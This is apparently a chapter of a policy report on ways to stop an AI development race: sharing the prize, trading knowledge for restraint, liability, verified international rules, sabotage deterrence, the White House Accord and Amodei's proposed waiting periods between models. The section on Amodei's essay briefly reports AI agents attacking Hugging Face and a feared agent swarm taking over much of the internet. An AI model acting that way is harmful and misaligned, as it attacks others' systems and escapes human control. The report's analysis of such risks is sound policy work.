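Racing is attractive when the winner gets much more than the loser, when hurrying has few downsides, and when holding back means losing. Most proposed remedies are meant to change one of these conditions. Some people instead propose threatening anyone who gets too far ahead, or persuading the leader to use its lead to work on safety.

### Sharing the prize

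Suppose again that hurrying costs a developer 3 and raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points. If the winner keeps the whole prize of 100, hurrying gains 7 on average. If the winner has to give 35 to charity, the gap between first and second place falls to 65 and hurrying gains 3.5. If the 35 goes to the loser instead, the gap falls to 30 and hurrying gains nothing. Paying the loser narrows the gap twice as much as giving the same sum to charity.

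In the best-known proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies promise to give away a rising share of their profits once those profits pass a set fraction of world output. The promise costs little to make early, when few companies expect to earn that much.

States might have to share the prize nearly equally to stop a race between them. With the numbers used earlier for Tan's model (a 15% risk, a deployment cost of 0.1 and catastrophe damage of 10), a state stops wanting to lead only if the follower gets about 44% of a prize worth 1. The follower's share has to be about 48% to close the "suicide region" for prizes of every size.

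All these promises take effect only after somebody has won. A court can make an ordinary company pay, but a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the court. Contestants can reduce this problem by acquiring shares in one another early. Google and Amazon, for example, have bought stakes in Anthropic. Shares don't help a government that mainly fears coercion, because money wouldn't restore its independence.

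Such a government might prefer guaranteed access to the winner's AI, which it could use to cure the same diseases and defend against the same cyberattacks. But a company can't guarantee access on its own government's behalf. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds and later relented, according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). A foreign government that had been counting on those models would have had no say in the decision.

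Companies could also merge their projects. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having fewer teams usually lowers the risk, and a single team would have no reason to skip any precaution. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter, saying it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

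According to the forecasts of November 2026, the leading companies are close to that point. OpenAI has not publicly named any rival that qualifies, and it still competes hard with Anthropic. Under its charter, OpenAI itself judges which rivals are aligned, how near they are to success and what assisting them would involve, so it can keep the promise without ever assisting a rival.

A merger would also put a great deal of power in a few hands, and a merged American project could look to China like the Manhattan Project it has been told to expect. A joint project between the two countries would avoid the second problem, but the closest precedent, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, failed. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Competitors will probably find it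 easier to merge before anyone is clearly ahead, since each then has some reason to insure itself against losing.

### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

A leader could try to pay a laggard to stop. Suppose the leader is at level 10, the laggard is at level 6, and each would advance one level a year. After five years of payments, the leader is at 15 and the laggard is still at 6, too far behind to be a threat, so the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. Paying everything at the start doesn't work either, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

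Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a deal in which the laggard gives up research on the most dangerous technology and the leader keeps sharing its other discoveries in return. If the leader in the example shares everything more than four years old, the laggard will be at 11 when the leader is at 15. The laggard could then start racing again if the leader broke the deal, which gives the leader a continuing reason to share. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's research and mistakes.

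Stafford and Trager find that when winning is very valuable, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leader has no need to bargain with a rival that is far behind, and a rival that is almost level probably has too good a chance of winning to give up. Nobody has converted the gap in their theoretical model into months, so it is hard to say whether the present gap between American and Chinese AI models falls within that range.

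Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly, because a leader that hides a discovery usually can't sell products based on it and so loses revenue. This argument is weaker than it was in 2022, because a company can now profit from keeping a model secret by using it to speed up its own research.

The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was an important reason why countries such as Egypt and Ukraine do not have nuclear weapons, though some countries also held back because nuclear-armed allies protected them.

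The help could speed up the work the laggard has promised to give up. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Peaceful and military uses are even harder to separate in AI, since a better training method can improve both a medical model and a military one. Sharing only old results limits the risk, because rivals would probably have found or copied them soon anyway. But a government that restricts chip sales to keep China behind is unlikely to send it research.

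### Making the racer pay

In Tan's model, the size of a catastrophe does not deter racing because both states suffer equally whoever caused it. Liability changes this by making only the state that deployed the AI pay. With the same numbers as before and no share of the prize for the follower, a liability of 5 is enough to stop a state from preferring to lead for a prize worth 1. Tan finds that removing the suicide region altogether requires a liability of at least twice *D*, the total damage to the two states, which is 20 here. Each state would then deploy only if the prize outweighed the expected harm to both.

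Nobody could collect damages after the worst catastrophes, but Tan replies that liability influences companies before a failure happens. A company deploying an unsafe AI can't know whether a failure will be small enough for the courts to survive, so the threat of a lawsuit should make it more careful about failures of every size.

In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a stronger remedy, in which courts would award punitive damages for small accidents that could have been catastrophes. Suppose a type of failure does $10 million of damage 999 times out of 1,000, and $10 trillion the other time. The average harm is about $10 billion, but a company that pays only for the actual damage will nearly always pay $10 million. If a court charged it $10 billion after each small accident, the company would pay for the risk before causing a disaster too large for it to cover. The proposal's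 weakness is that the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

Lawmakers and companies also disagree about when a developer should be liable. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying safety laws shouldn't excuse them. He thinks liability can't replace regulation. American courts can find a racing company negligent even if it was as careful as its competitors. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held tugboats at fault for losing barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most tug owners didn't supply them.

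Representative Ro Khanna wants criminal penalties as well, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). The threat of prison could deter an executive whose company could never pay for the damage. Neither kind of penalty would do much to restrain a government, which can usually decide whether anyone may sue it.

### Rules that bind everyone

A company that slows down alone may fall behind, and Gan finds that its restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. But companies that write such a rule themselves risk breaking competition law. The two bakeries in the earlier example would both earn more if they agreed to close on Sundays, and competition authorities would call that a cartel. AI companies that agreed to develop models more slowly might also raise their profits, so outsiders would have reason to question whether safety was the real motive.

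Congress could set the rule instead. The Frontier Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July 2026, would require audits scaled to a company's revenue and resources. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the original bill would also let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power might stop one reckless company, but it wouldn't set a common pace for all of them. The bill had not become law by early December.

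American law can't bind China, so a rule covering both countries would have to be international, and it would need inspectors. Most proposals have inspectors start with computing hardware, because chips and data centres are easier to find than ideas.

| What inspectors could check | What they would learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where the largest data centres are | What the computers are doing |
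| Chip sales and serial numbers | Roughly how many advanced chips a country has | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Records of a training run | Whether the developer trained the model as it declared | Training on undeclared chips |
| Work inside the company, through resident evaluators | How staff train and use models | Anything the company keeps from the evaluators |

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a way to check training records. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training. The developer would later hand over its account of the training, and inspectors would rerun short stretches to see whether they led from one saved copy to the next. This way, inspectors could catch a false account without repeating the whole run.

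Progress in AI makes such checks harder. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 3,700 in three years, which would be much easier to hide. AI is also doing more of the research, which makes it riskier for inspectors to ignore chips that are running models rather than training them. A thousand copies of a model designing its successor use chips in much the same way as a thousand copies writing software for customers.

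Inspection can deter states from cheating on an agreement to pause even if it misses some violations. Suppose two equal states share a 15% risk of catastrophe if either races, and catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, each state can expect 0.50 if both pause, 0.70 if it races alone and about 0.28 if both race. A state caught early enough for its rival to catch up ends up in an even race, so cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors catch about 47% of violations that early. If catastrophe is twice as bad, catching 12% is enough.

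The value of verification depends heavily on how early it detects violations. Tan expects it to slow a race during development but to become unstable near the end, when a state might break the agreement and win before anyone could respond. He suggests combining verification with prize-sharing, so that a state close to winning has less to gain by breaking the rules.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, described a harsher way to discourage racing, through the threat of sabotage. If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. A state that expected this would have little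 reason to try.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, describes a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that this already roughly describes the world, because large AI projects are so easy to sabotage, and that states should make the arrangement more stable. For example, governments could make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, and build data centres far from cities.

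Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everybody can see, but sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, so detection and timing matter much more. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argued in 2025 that the proposal lacked clear red lines and that states might not recognise a dangerous project in time. In the earlier example of a tenfold speed-up, a rival that started four months behind and took three months to notice would by then be 31 months behind, measured at the ordinary pace of progress. An earlier red line would leave more time to act but would also forbid more harmless projects.

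RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that sabotage would reliably work or that the victim would tolerate it. A developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere and move its work to better-protected sites. Attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

Deterrence also has to make restraint safer than racing. A government that might lose its data centres to an attack based on a false suspicion has less to gain by holding back and more reason to hide its projects. Defenders of this approach reply that nuclear deterrence survived with fairly vague red lines, and that rivals will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anyone endorses it. That temptation is a good reason to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack, but governments would then need much of the same monitoring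 that an agreement to hold back would require.

### The people building it ask for time

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among the signatories. According to the letter, every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

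Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the signers were asking for the ability to slow down later, so people could sign even if they didn't think it was time to slow down. Sam Altman didn't sign, but in an interview published the same day, he said that the industry might have to pace development, ARY News reports. He wanted to do this without it feeling like collusion or regulatory capture, which is when rules come to serve the companies they are meant to control.

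In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now that researchers could learn more from them, he believed an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk.

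His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

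Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI later made a similar commitment. Resident evaluators could see much of what satellites and chip records don't show, including unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have so far not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown two days after Amodei's essay. He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN.

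### The White House Accord

Trump's alternative was the voluntary safety agreement of 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hindustan Times, others attended the meeting but didn't sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella.

Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team and then an independent outside evaluator would check that the monitoring worked, and a committee of the company's board would receive the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a passage in which the companies accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

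According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump called the Accord "morally binding". But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so one company could choose a much more lenient examiner than another.

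The audits could still be useful. A company that expects an outsider to inspect its monitoring has a reason to improve it, and an outsider may find faults that the company's own staff have missed or grown used to. But the Accord sets no limit on speed. Gan applied his model to it and found that it wouldn't slow the race, because each company can still choose how much computing to use to make its AI more capable, and gains as much as before from using more.

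The Accord also does little to build trust between competitors. Each company's audit reports go to its own board, so OpenAI would learn little about Anthropic's precautions, and Chinese developers would learn even less about either. Publishing even short, comparable summaries would help.

### Waiting before building the next model

On 30 November, Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would also require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, and let the government block unsafe models. The most novel part is a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies can use a new model to help build the next one.

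The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

A wait delays research by less than its full length, because the company can keep using its old model in the meantime. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company does half as much work during the wait as it would with the new model, so the wait delays research by half its length. The table gives the delay for each new model, taking 75 days as the middle of Amodei's range.

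| How much faster research goes with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 38 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 68 days |

The rule is therefore a small burden when each model is only slightly better than the last, and has its largest effect during an intelligence explosion, when it is needed most. But the wait in Anthropic's version is very short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls it inadequate and imagines that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six of 75 days would add up to 15 months.

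Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think even a longer wait would be too weak and want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and because he expects enormous benefits from the technology and thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's answer would show how much of his opposition depends on China.

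Other critics think the proposals go too far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

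It is reasonable to worry that audits would hurt newcomers. If an audit cost $50 million, Anthropic could pay for it with less than a day's revenue at its third-quarter pace, while a small competitor might go bankrupt. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but a growing company would eventually have to pay. A waiting period that applies only to frontier models does nearly the opposite, because it holds back the leader and gives everyone else time to catch up. It would protect the leader only if it also stopped followers from using better models once they had them.

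Opponents also say that slowing American companies would help China, and the numbers partly support them. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei himself thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, and the measurements described earlier suggest a lead of about four months. Suppose an American company trains two frontier models a year, each of which doubles the speed of research. Two 75-day waits would set the company back about two and a half months a year, and a four-month lead would disappear in about 19 months if China's pace didn't change.

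Amodei wants to slow China down as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. If these worked, American companies could wait longer with less risk of losing their lead. But they could make the third step of his plan harder, because a laggard that falls far behind may race more desperately, and the leader may see less need to offer it a deal.
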